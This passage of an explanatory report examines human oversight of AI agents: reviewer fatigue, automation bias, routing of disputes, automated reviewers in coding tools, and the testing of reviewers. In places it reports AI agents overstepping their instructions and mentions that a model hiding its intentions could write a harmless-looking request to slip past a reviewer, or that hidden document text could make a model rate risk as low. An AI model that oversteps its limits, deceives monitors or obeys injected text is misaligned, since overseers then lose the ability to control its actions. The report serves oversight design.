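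The six-to-one ratio compares agents' hours with employees' hours, so it does not measure fan-out. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that the count covers sessions employees started themselves and adds up the hours of all the subagents. Several subagents may work in one session and send the employee only one question between them. The count excludes waits of more than 30 minutes, so shorter waits may count as work. It assumes each employee works 40 hours a week, but agents can keep running at night.

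The waiting time in the 80% figure can include hours when nobody is at work. If an agent asks a question at six in the evening and gets an answer at nine the next morning, the session has 15 hours of waiting, even if the decision took one minute. A 40-hour work week is only 24% of the full week, so sessions that stay open overnight or over a weekend could produce a high figure without anyone being overworked. The figure also covers every kind of human input, such as new instructions and approvals, so it does not show how much of the waiting was due to disputes between agents.

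It also does not show how much harm the waiting did. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so a long wait may do little harm unless someone needs the result.

The amount of material to read is stronger evidence that people cannot review everything. Hochstein gives the report's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week of agent output at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. Employees there have to choose what to read, and the agents' own requests are a poor guide. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with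 trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones. A system that orders its queue by urgency would have to judge urgency from something other than the tone of those requests.

Managing the agents also takes time. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account, dates the rise to between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Meta-work includes writing instructions for groups of agents, arranging for agents to review each other and building dashboards to monitor them. The figures are shares of sessions, not working time, and come from an automatic classifier applied to a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries.

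The load calculation leaves out this kind of work. If an arbiter spent 22% of an eight-hour day on it, about 6.2 hours would remain, enough for 62 of the 72 disputes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents do more than people can review "oversight saturation". It warns that saturation can set in unnoticed long before anything fails, partly because tired reviewers start to approve requests by reflex.

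### Assigning disputes to several arbiters

The cost rule assumes that the company can buy as many reviews as it needs. When the arbiters are fully booked, reviewing one dispute means not reviewing another. If 180 disputes arrive and the arbiters can decide only 80, the company should choose the 80 where it expects a review to save the most. With several arbiters, it also has to decide who gets which dispute.

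Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, propose a method called DeCCaF for making both choices together. One model estimates how likely the AI is to be right on each case, and another estimates the same for each person. The second model needs only one person's decision on each past case, which is usually all that a company has. A program then searches for the assignment with the lowest total expected cost:

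total cost = sum over all cases of (cost of an error × chance that whoever decides is wrong)

Each person has a limit on how many cases they can receive. The company can change these limits every day, for example when someone is on holiday, without retraining the models.

Considering all the cases together matters because the best arbiter for one dispute may be needed more for another. Suppose one dispute is about a blurred receipt, another is about company policy, and Ana and Ben each have time for only one.

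| | Ana's chance of being right | Ben's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred receipt | 95% | 90% |
| Company policy | 90% | 60% |

Ana is more accurate on both disputes. If the router assigns the receipt dispute first and gives it to her, Ben gets the policy dispute. The expected number of errors is then 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, which costs $9 at $20 per error. Swapping the two assignments lowers the expected number to 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, which costs $4, even though the receipt dispute then goes to the less accurate arbiter.

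Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, each with a limited workload. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives, but did no better in some scenarios. Real analysts may be less predictable, and their accuracy may fall as their caseload grows. The method limits how many cases each person receives but not how long each case waits, so a company with urgent disputes would still need to manage the queue.

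Alves and colleagues also argue against earlier methods that train the AI to concentrate on the cases it will probably keep. An AI trained that way becomes worse at the cases that usually go to people, which is a problem if an analyst is absent and the AI has to decide them. Alves and colleagues therefore train the AI on every kind of case, separately from the model that predicts people's accuracy.

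## What happens to judgement as the caseload grows?

An arbiter who needs six minutes per dispute can fit 72 into a working day, but the seventieth may not get the same care as the first. Four problems can lower the quality of review. Approval fatigue is the decline of a reviewer's scrutiny after many similar requests. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily, and it can affect even the first case of the day. Vigilance, or alertness to rare events, tends to fall the longer a person watches. Loss of skill happens more slowly. People who stop doing a job themselves may get worse at noticing when an agent does it badly.

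The best evidence comes from studies of people approving an agent's actions, checking its code or reading medical images, rather than settling disputes between agents.

### Approval fatigue

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

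The approval rate alone does not measure how carefully people review, because it depends mainly on how often the agent proposes something objectionable. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses all ten, plus 290 harmless ones because another approach seems better, while a careless reviewer refuses one of the ten and 299 harmless ones. Both approve 97%. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, either because they read plans more carefully than prompts or because plans give them more to object to.

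A rising approval rate is ambiguous too. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes on GitHub. Their average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. But their comments did not become less informative by four standard measures, and the agents' code may have improved. Constant approval doesn't prove trust either, since software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing permission information because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload.

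Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and the drop may have another cause even though it looks like fatigue. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random, and the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check.

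Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. Prompts often leave out what a reviewer needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains raw rows.

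Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, 43% when they saw the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. A fourth group saw the same facts arranged around the consequence of the action and approved 24%, though the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. Twelve decisions are unlikely to exhaust anyone, so most of the improvement probably came from better information. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the best one.

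Some users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. Some reports involved both.

### Automation bias

Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers showed automation bias when they followed the AI's wrong verdicts. People can also trust automatic checks too much. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

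Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it. A company therefore can't rely on arbiters to report that their judgement is slipping, although unusually quick decisions may be a warning.

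An agent can also narrow what a person looks at without recommending anything. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they focused on the path the agent chose, and two inspected only the tab it had opened and missed manipulated alternatives in other tabs.

Disputes offer some protection against automatic approval, because an arbiter who sees two conflicting answers cannot accept both. The arbiter can still fall into the habit of siding with the majority or with the agent that is usually right.

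### Vigilance when faults are rare

Psychologists call the loss of alertness over time the vigilance decrement. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) defines it by how the probability of critical errors grows with time on the task.

Some of the clearest figures come from radiology. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a later study of 197 radiologists, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. That study compared times of day, so it does not show how much of the fall came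 from the number of cases.

Rare faults seem to be easier to miss than common ones. Anthropic's testers each met one dangerous command, and 13.6% refused it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of all requests were unsafe, and volunteers shown a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe ones. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to rarity alone. For instance, the volunteers only had to approve or deny requests, while the testers were busy coding.

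Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that alertness can fade after a single correct task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task on which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

In the expense example, the rarity of errors is a bigger problem for audits than for disputes, because every dispute contains an error and most claims the agents agree on do not. The company could mix the audited claims with the disputes and hide the agents' answers, so that the arbiter does not know which claims are probably fine.

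### Loss of skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this worry to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails.

The evidence for skill loss among people who review agents is much weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity, but these findings don't measure whether those people can still catch mistakes. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their own coding skills were "getting rusty". To measure any loss, researchers would have to follow reviewers over months and test them without AI.

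The effect of skill is clearer. Programmers who called themselves advanced fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how well people caught defects, so there was no sign that frequent delegation had already damaged their skills.

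### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers tire, escalating more cases could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple model. An AI guard gives each of a coding agent's proposed actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person's reliability is the chance of stopping a dangerous action. It is perfect up to a capacity of C cases, then falls by 0.02 per case to a floor of 0.2:

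r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of the case in the reviewer's queue. If C is 25, the forty-fifth case is 20 past capacity, so its reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. From the sixty-fifth case on, the reviewer stops only one dangerous action in five.

Dangerous actions can get through when the guard never escalates them or when a tired reviewer approves them. Escalating more cases reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second.

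| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best rate | Dangerous actions that pass if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, a needless review moves every later case one place down the curve. If the reviewer goes on to reach the floor, about 40 later cases each lose 0.02 of reliability. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's set are dangerous, so one needless review early on makes the reviewer miss about 0.5 more dangerous actions on average.

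These results come from a simulation on 125 actions that Turan chose to be difficult, and no real person reviewed them. Turan acknowledges that the benefit of escalating less follows from the assumed fatigue. The simulation also includes no rest for the reviewer. If three fresh people, each with a capacity of 50, shared the 125 actions, or one person recovered fully after every 50, the same formula would give perfect reliability throughout, and escalating everything would be the safest policy.

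The assumed decline is also very steep. The radiologists in the 1997 study lost 12 percentage points over 100 readings, while the reviewer in Turan's model loses as much in six cases. At the radiologists' rate, ten needless reviews would let through at most about one dangerous action on average. But real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. A company can therefore conclude from the model that needless escalations may lead reviewers to miss dangerous actions, but not that 72% is the right escalation rate. Fatigue is also a security problem, because an attacker can hide a harmful request among many harmless ones.

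### Routing around fatigue

A fixed threshold doesn't account for the arbiter getting tired. Under the cost rule, the threshold for escalating an expense claim depends on the arbiter's accuracy. If accuracy drops from 95% in the morning to 80% by late afternoon, the threshold falls from 70% to 55%. A claim with a 60% chance of being right should then go to the arbiter in the morning but not in the late afternoon.

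Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, trains a router to make this adjustment. The router assigns each case to the person or the AI, based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already decided. It learns by trial and error to maximise accuracy while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits. Because each case a person decides makes them less reliable on later ones, the router can learn to save them for the cases where they help most.

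The simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then tires along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp[k(n − m)])

Here n is the number of cases the person has decided, k sets how steeply accuracy declines, and m is the number of cases at which the decline is half complete. With a peak of 95% and a base of 50%, accuracy after m cases is 72.5%. Turan's reviewer has no warm-up, and their accuracy declines in a straight line.

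Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images, scoring each method by its accuracy across different divisions of work between the person and the AI. FALCON scored 74.0 on a set of everyday objects, against 71.0 for the best alternative, and led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three sets. They also tested the everyday objects with fatigue patterns the router had not been specifically trained on. In those tests, FALCON led by 4.2 points when the simulated person tired quickly and by 2.5 when the person hardly tired.

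These tests used only simulated people. FALCON still came first when Zhang and colleagues used the decline from the 1997 mammogram study, but they applied it to a simulated reader of colon slides. The simulated people recover only between sessions, so the method cannot show how long a break should be.

Mou and colleagues base routing on whether the person's recent decisions were right, rather than on an assumed fatigue curve, so their router can also adjust when someone recovers after lunch. This requires fairly quick feedback on those decisions, which arbiters often lack, for example in breast screening.

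Both methods give the AI the cases that a tired person should not decide. For disputes this can be a poor choice, because the agents have already failed to agree. If waiting would do little harm, the system could instead hold the dispute until a rested person is available.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these problems into a single argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents can take costly or irreversible actions, and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance, so a person has to supervise them while they work. That person faces more plans, tool calls and results than anyone can read, along with repeated requests for approval. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. Their skills also fade because the agent does the work that would have kept them in practice.

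They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate and train their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careful review even harder.

The evidence supports the idea that scrutiny can fall within a session, but the decline isn't inevitable. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of their session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier code had done. Everyone received this feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The claims about lasting skill loss and the training loop are plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues' paper measures neither.

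Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Consistent with this, Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with agents did not help people catch defects. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better tools are necessary but will not solve the problem, partly because explanations can mislead and users rarely examine them closely. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best display more than halved unsafe approvals, but a quarter of the unsafe requests still passed.

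Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Developers could group related actions into one review, let agents act freely within set limits, add automatic checks and have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. Employers could plant known errors, enforce breaks, rotate staff and have them practise without AI.

Asking people less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set rules for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to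 11, but this group approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Part of that difference arises because people who chose "never" for a type of action were not asked about it. But even counting automatic refusals, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to this group instead of at random, so the comparison is not a clean experiment.

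Automatic checks have stronger support. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had refused only six, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Less tired reviewers might have added more. The check is weaker on realistic cases. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

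Planted errors could show whether an arbiter's accuracy is falling, which approval rates cannot do. If one dispute in 20 has a known answer, an arbiter with 72 disputes a day will spend 24 minutes on about four of these, and will complete about 80 in a month of 20 working days. If the arbiter gets 80% of them right, the true rate is probably between 70% and 87%, so the company would notice a large decline but could miss a small one. Planted errors might also keep arbiters alert, but Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of any one error would soon wear off.

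Practice without AI is harder to justify by skill loss alone, because researchers have measured so little skill loss in this setting. But the practice can also provide the company's audit sample if an arbiter decides some randomly chosen claims from the receipts, without seeing the agents' answers.

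## How do companies run human arbitration and limit its load?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a design for settling disputes in which a person is the last resort. In *Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, agents handle routine coordination among themselves. When two agents have incompatible goals, one requests arbitration, which activates a separate AI agent used only to settle conflicts. AWS calls this agent an arbiter, but "arbitration agent" makes it clearer that it is not a person.

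The arbitration agent looks up the company's stored rules, applies one and sends its decision back to the agents involved. AWS suggests rules that settle conflicts over a shared resource by priority order, settle conflicting decisions by confidence score, and roll back an action that broke a constraint. If no rule resolves the conflict, the system sends a person a notification or a ticket.

Suppose one expense agent files a minibar charge under meals with 85% confidence, and another rejects it as a private expense with 70% confidence. The arbitration agent compares the scores and files the charge under meals without involving a person. If the scores were equal, or if the company had excluded minibar charges from automatic settlement, a human arbiter would get a ticket. AWS does not define an unresolvable conflict, so each company has to decide which conflicts its rules can't resolve.

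The confidence rule is the weakest part of the design. It works only if 85% confidence means the same for both agents, but models differ widely in how much they overstate their accuracy, so the more overconfident agent may win most disputes. A confidence score also can't settle whether the company should pay for minibars. The process starts only when an agent requests arbitration, so it misses conflicts the agents don't detect and errors they share.

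AWS also recommends tracking which pairs of agents conflict most often, so that developers can fix the cause. This may be the easiest way to reduce the load. If 30 of the arbiter's 72 daily disputes come from one ambiguous sentence in the expense policy, rewriting that sentence saves three hours a day. But agents may stop disagreeing because they have started to make the same mistake, so the company should audit some of the claims the agents agree on after the change.

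Companies at the top of the five-level maturity scale in AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* continually adjust their arbitration rules using monitoring data. If those data cover only disputes, the rules will have the same blind spot. Both pages are advice to customers, and AWS reports no test of how well the design works.

When a case reaches a person, AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends showing the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. Fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study over-relied on an AI's reasoning, so a company could show the evidence first and reveal the agent's reasoning only after the arbiter has recorded a decision.

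### Products that ask people less often

Coding agents now settle many disputes between an agent that proposes an action and a second model that objects to it. OpenAI's Codex, for example, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the user's computer, and needs approval for actions outside it, such as contacting a blocked website. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode of that name, in which a reviewer agent decides whether to approve these actions instead of the user. The reviewer sees the conversation and the results of earlier steps, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. If it refuses, Codex must find a safer route or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, the system interrupts Codex.

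*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, the other 720 would all have interrupted the user. The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking, approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, and the user had to decide about the other three.

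The user therefore saw fewer than half of the disputes between the two agents and none of the 713 actions on which they agreed. In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far in pursuing its task, so about one in ten would have gone ahead without a person seeing it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not look.

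Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code is similar, but it returns decisions to the user sooner. If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so the comparison does not prove that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic also says that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, but they may have been more productive already.

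Microsoft's Copilot Studio divides approvals into stages. Microsoft's *Advanced approvals in agent flows (preview)* describes a workflow that pauses at each stage until the assigned person responds, with conditions that can skip a stage or send the request elsewhere. Microsoft later added stages in which an AI model approves or rejects the request. By default, a rejection at any stage ends the process. If an AI stage comes first and keeps that default, a person reviews only the requests the AI approved and never sees the ones it wrongly rejected.

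Microsoft promises that the AI stages will reduce errors because "AI follows your rules exactly", but its announcement gives no error rates. A separate Microsoft training page gives a fictional example in which a company called Adventure Works uses reviewers' feedback to cut the share of requests they reject from 28% to 12%.

Other features leave the choice with the user. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), an independent blog post, explains how Codex can make several attempts at a task in separate containers. The user then compares the proposed code changes and applies one. This catches differences that a router might have ignored, but it gives the user more to check. If one attempt takes six minutes to check, four take 24 minutes, even if they are nearly identical.

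Microsoft's Researcher offers both approaches. Council leaves the comparison to the user, while Critique, the default, has one model write a draft and another revise it before the user sees it. gauravanand reports that Critique improved factual accuracy, depth and presentation over a single model, as judged by GPT-5.2. Users have less to read with Critique than with Council, but they don't find out what the second model objected to.

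### How laboratories divide up preference labels

AI laboratories also have to ration human judgement when they collect preference labels, each of which records the better of two answers. They use the labels to train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. Human labelling is slow and expensive, but AI judges have biases of their own.

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues built a router that assigns each pair of answers to a person or an AI for labeling. They collected human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs, trained reward models on different mixtures of the two, and used the results to train the router to predict which pairs should go to people. Reward models trained on the router's mixture outperformed those trained on only human or only AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety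 concerns.

A laboratory using this router can tolerate a wrong label on one pair if the reward model improves overall, but in arbitration a wrong decision on an expense claim affects a particular employee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that the value of a label also depends on which annotator gives it. A laboratory with a limited budget should therefore choose which annotator to ask as well as which question.

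Laboratories can also reuse human judgements. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers gave AI judges almost the same written guideline as the human annotators, and up to eight labelled examples. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a judge that reads people's notes on what was sensitive or relevant in two earlier responses to the same task, then compares new responses. It is instructed to treat the notes as guidance, not ground truth, because annotators can disagree or miss a leak. A few notes can therefore guide many comparisons, but the AI decides each one.

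### What each saving gives up

Risk tiers reserve people's time for the decisions that matter most. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions alone, has them notify someone of medium-risk ones, and requires approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. AWS's page on critical decisions is stricter and calls for one reviewer even for low-risk changes to data.

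AWS gives a more specific example for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. An agent may renew someone's benefits only if the person's income has not changed and the agent's confidence is at least 92%. Otherwise a caseworker decides. AWS doesn't explain why it chose 92%. Under the cost rule, that threshold makes sense if the caseworker is always right and a wrong decision costs 12.5 times as much as a review.

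Risk tiers let small mistakes go through unseen. When the two equally accurate expense agents disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right half the time. Suppose the company automatically settles 40 of its 72 daily disputes because a mistake on any of them would cost only $4. It saves $200 and four hours of review, and makes about 20 mistakes, which cost $80. The savings outweigh the mistakes overall, but the policy is still a bad deal for an employee who loses several small claims every month.

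AWS also warns against letting a language model assign the tier after reading the request, because text hidden in a document could cause the model to rate the risk as low. AWS recommends fixed rules, optionally supplemented by a model's assessment.

Having an AI arbitrate first saves time, and is worthwhile if the AI is accurate enough. If an arbitration agent settles 48 of the 72 disputes and gets 85% of them right, it saves $240 in reviews and makes about seven mistakes, which cost $144. Below 75% accuracy, the threshold from the cost rule, its mistakes would cost more than the reviews it replaces. The human arbiter would need 2.4 hours for the other 24 disputes at the usual rate, but these are probably the hardest, so the arbiter may take longer on each and make more mistakes.

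If agents act first and a person reviews the action later, the agents wait less, but the reviewers have just as much work unless the company reviews only some of the actions. This approach is also safe only while someone can still undo the action. The company can recover an overpaid claim from the employee's next salary, but it can't recall confidential data that an agent has sent to a client. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that an organisation cannot reverse such a transfer on its own. Even within one company, other agents may use a mistaken figure before anyone corrects it.

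Batching lets the arbiter settle similar disputes together. If 20 claims depend on whether the company pays for a spouse's dinner, reviewing them separately would take two hours, while one careful decision might take 20 minutes. However, claims have to wait until there are enough for a batch, and one wrong ruling produces 20 mistakes. The arbiter may also miss a claim that differs from the rest, such as one where the client had invited the spouse.

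A standing approval extends the same idea to future cases. AWS advises companies to limit each one to a specific command or resource and make it easy to withdraw. Users often grant much broader approvals. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had approved every shell command in advance, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which can start almost any program.

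Limiting each reviewer's load reduces the agents' output rather than the share of cases that people see. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and period. If the agents' disputes exceed that limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the least important ones or add reviewers. One arbiter limited to 72 disputes a day can support 1,000 claims a day if 7.2% of them are escalated. If 10% are escalated, the agents have to slow down to 720 claims a day.

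AWS advises adjusting the thresholds for each risk tier when reviewers are tired. If this means sending them fewer cases, the agents can keep working at full speed, but more mistakes may get through unseen. Slowing the agents instead causes delays that everyone will notice, which gives managers a reason to hire another reviewer or fix the source of the disputes.

### Testing the reviewers

To detect overload, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking how long requests have been waiting, how much time reviewers spend on each, how many they approve per hour, and how often they override the agents. Most of these measures are ambiguous on their own.

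| Change in the records | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers override agents less often | The agents have improved | Reviewers approve requests by reflex |
| Reviewers spend less time on each case | The cases or the display have become clearer | Reviewers have stopped reading the evidence |
| The oldest request has waited less time | The arbiter has enough time | The arbiter is rushing |
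| Agents escalate fewer cases | The agents make fewer mistakes | The agents share more errors or have become overconfident |

Planted errors can help distinguish the explanations in the first three rows, because the company already knows the right answers. The company needs an audit sample for the last row, because the arbiter does not see cases the router keeps.

The Gradient Institute suggests that companies test reviewers with cases whose answers are known. A company can invent such cases, or take old ones and give people plenty of time and resources to establish the right answers. It then mixes the cases into the normal queue and measures how many errors reviewers catch under their usual workload.

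For example, the expense company could have two experienced auditors study 50 old disputes without time pressure. If an arbiter with a full queue agrees with the auditors on 40 of them, the arbiter's accuracy is about 80%. Testing the same arbiter on similar cases during a quiet week would show how much of the 20% shortfall comes from the workload. The company must also make sure that nobody pays a fake claim that the arbiter approves. In Anthropic's test, approving the planted prompt could not run anything dangerous, because the vendor had changed only the text on the screen.

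Planted errors measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake the company thought to include. The Gradient Institute therefore also recommends asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in finished workflows, why it happened, and where someone could have intervened. An arbiter who can explain a decision only by repeating the agents' final answers may not have understood the dispute. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent or roll back its work. The framework does not include a safe number of cases per reviewer or tests of its recommendations, so a company has to find its own limits.

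### Is the whole system reliable enough?

A company also needs to know whether its agents and reviewers together are accurate enough to use. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe READY, the evaluation in which two almost equally accurate systems needed very different amounts of review. It calculates the reliability of the combined system as

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

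where c is the share of cases that the system accepts without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, kept 70.4% of its cases and was right on about 84% of them. If reviewers are right on 90% of the others, overall reliability is about 86%.

Chatrath and colleagues, who work mainly at the data company Scale AI, tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers used half of the cases to find the confidence threshold that needed the least human review while beating the 76% reliability target by five points. They then tested the same threshold on the other half. A system qualified only if its estimated reliability still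 reached the target after the researchers allowed for the limited number of cases.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to a person | Lowest human accuracy needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | Does not qualify |

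GLM-5.2 shows why the second half of the cases matters. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%, so it did not qualify. The other 15 systems did, although Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person. It used only five different confidence levels, so no threshold could separate its safer answers from its riskier ones well enough.

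The percentages of cases sent to people are higher than the minimum needed to reach 76%. Sonnet's estimated reliability was almost ten points above that target, partly because of the safety margin and partly because a system can set its threshold only at confidence levels it uses. A larger test would give more certainty and might allow people to review fewer cases.

The biggest weakness is that the researchers assumed the reviewers were 90% accurate instead of measuring their accuracy. If reviewers were only 80% accurate, three of the 15 systems would no longer qualify: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3. Their accuracy could well be that low, because escalated cases tend to be harder than average. The assumption also limits what the combined system can achieve. For a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people.

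A company could use the same method for disputes by replacing the confidence threshold with a vote margin. It should measure h by planting errors in disputed cases that its own arbiters review at their normal workload. It can recalculate from the saved results if it later changes the reliability target or the cost of a review, but it has to run the test again if it changes the model.

### What the law requires

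The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not set an escalation rate. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An arbiter who has 300 disputes a day and no power to stop the agents would be hard to reconcile with either article.

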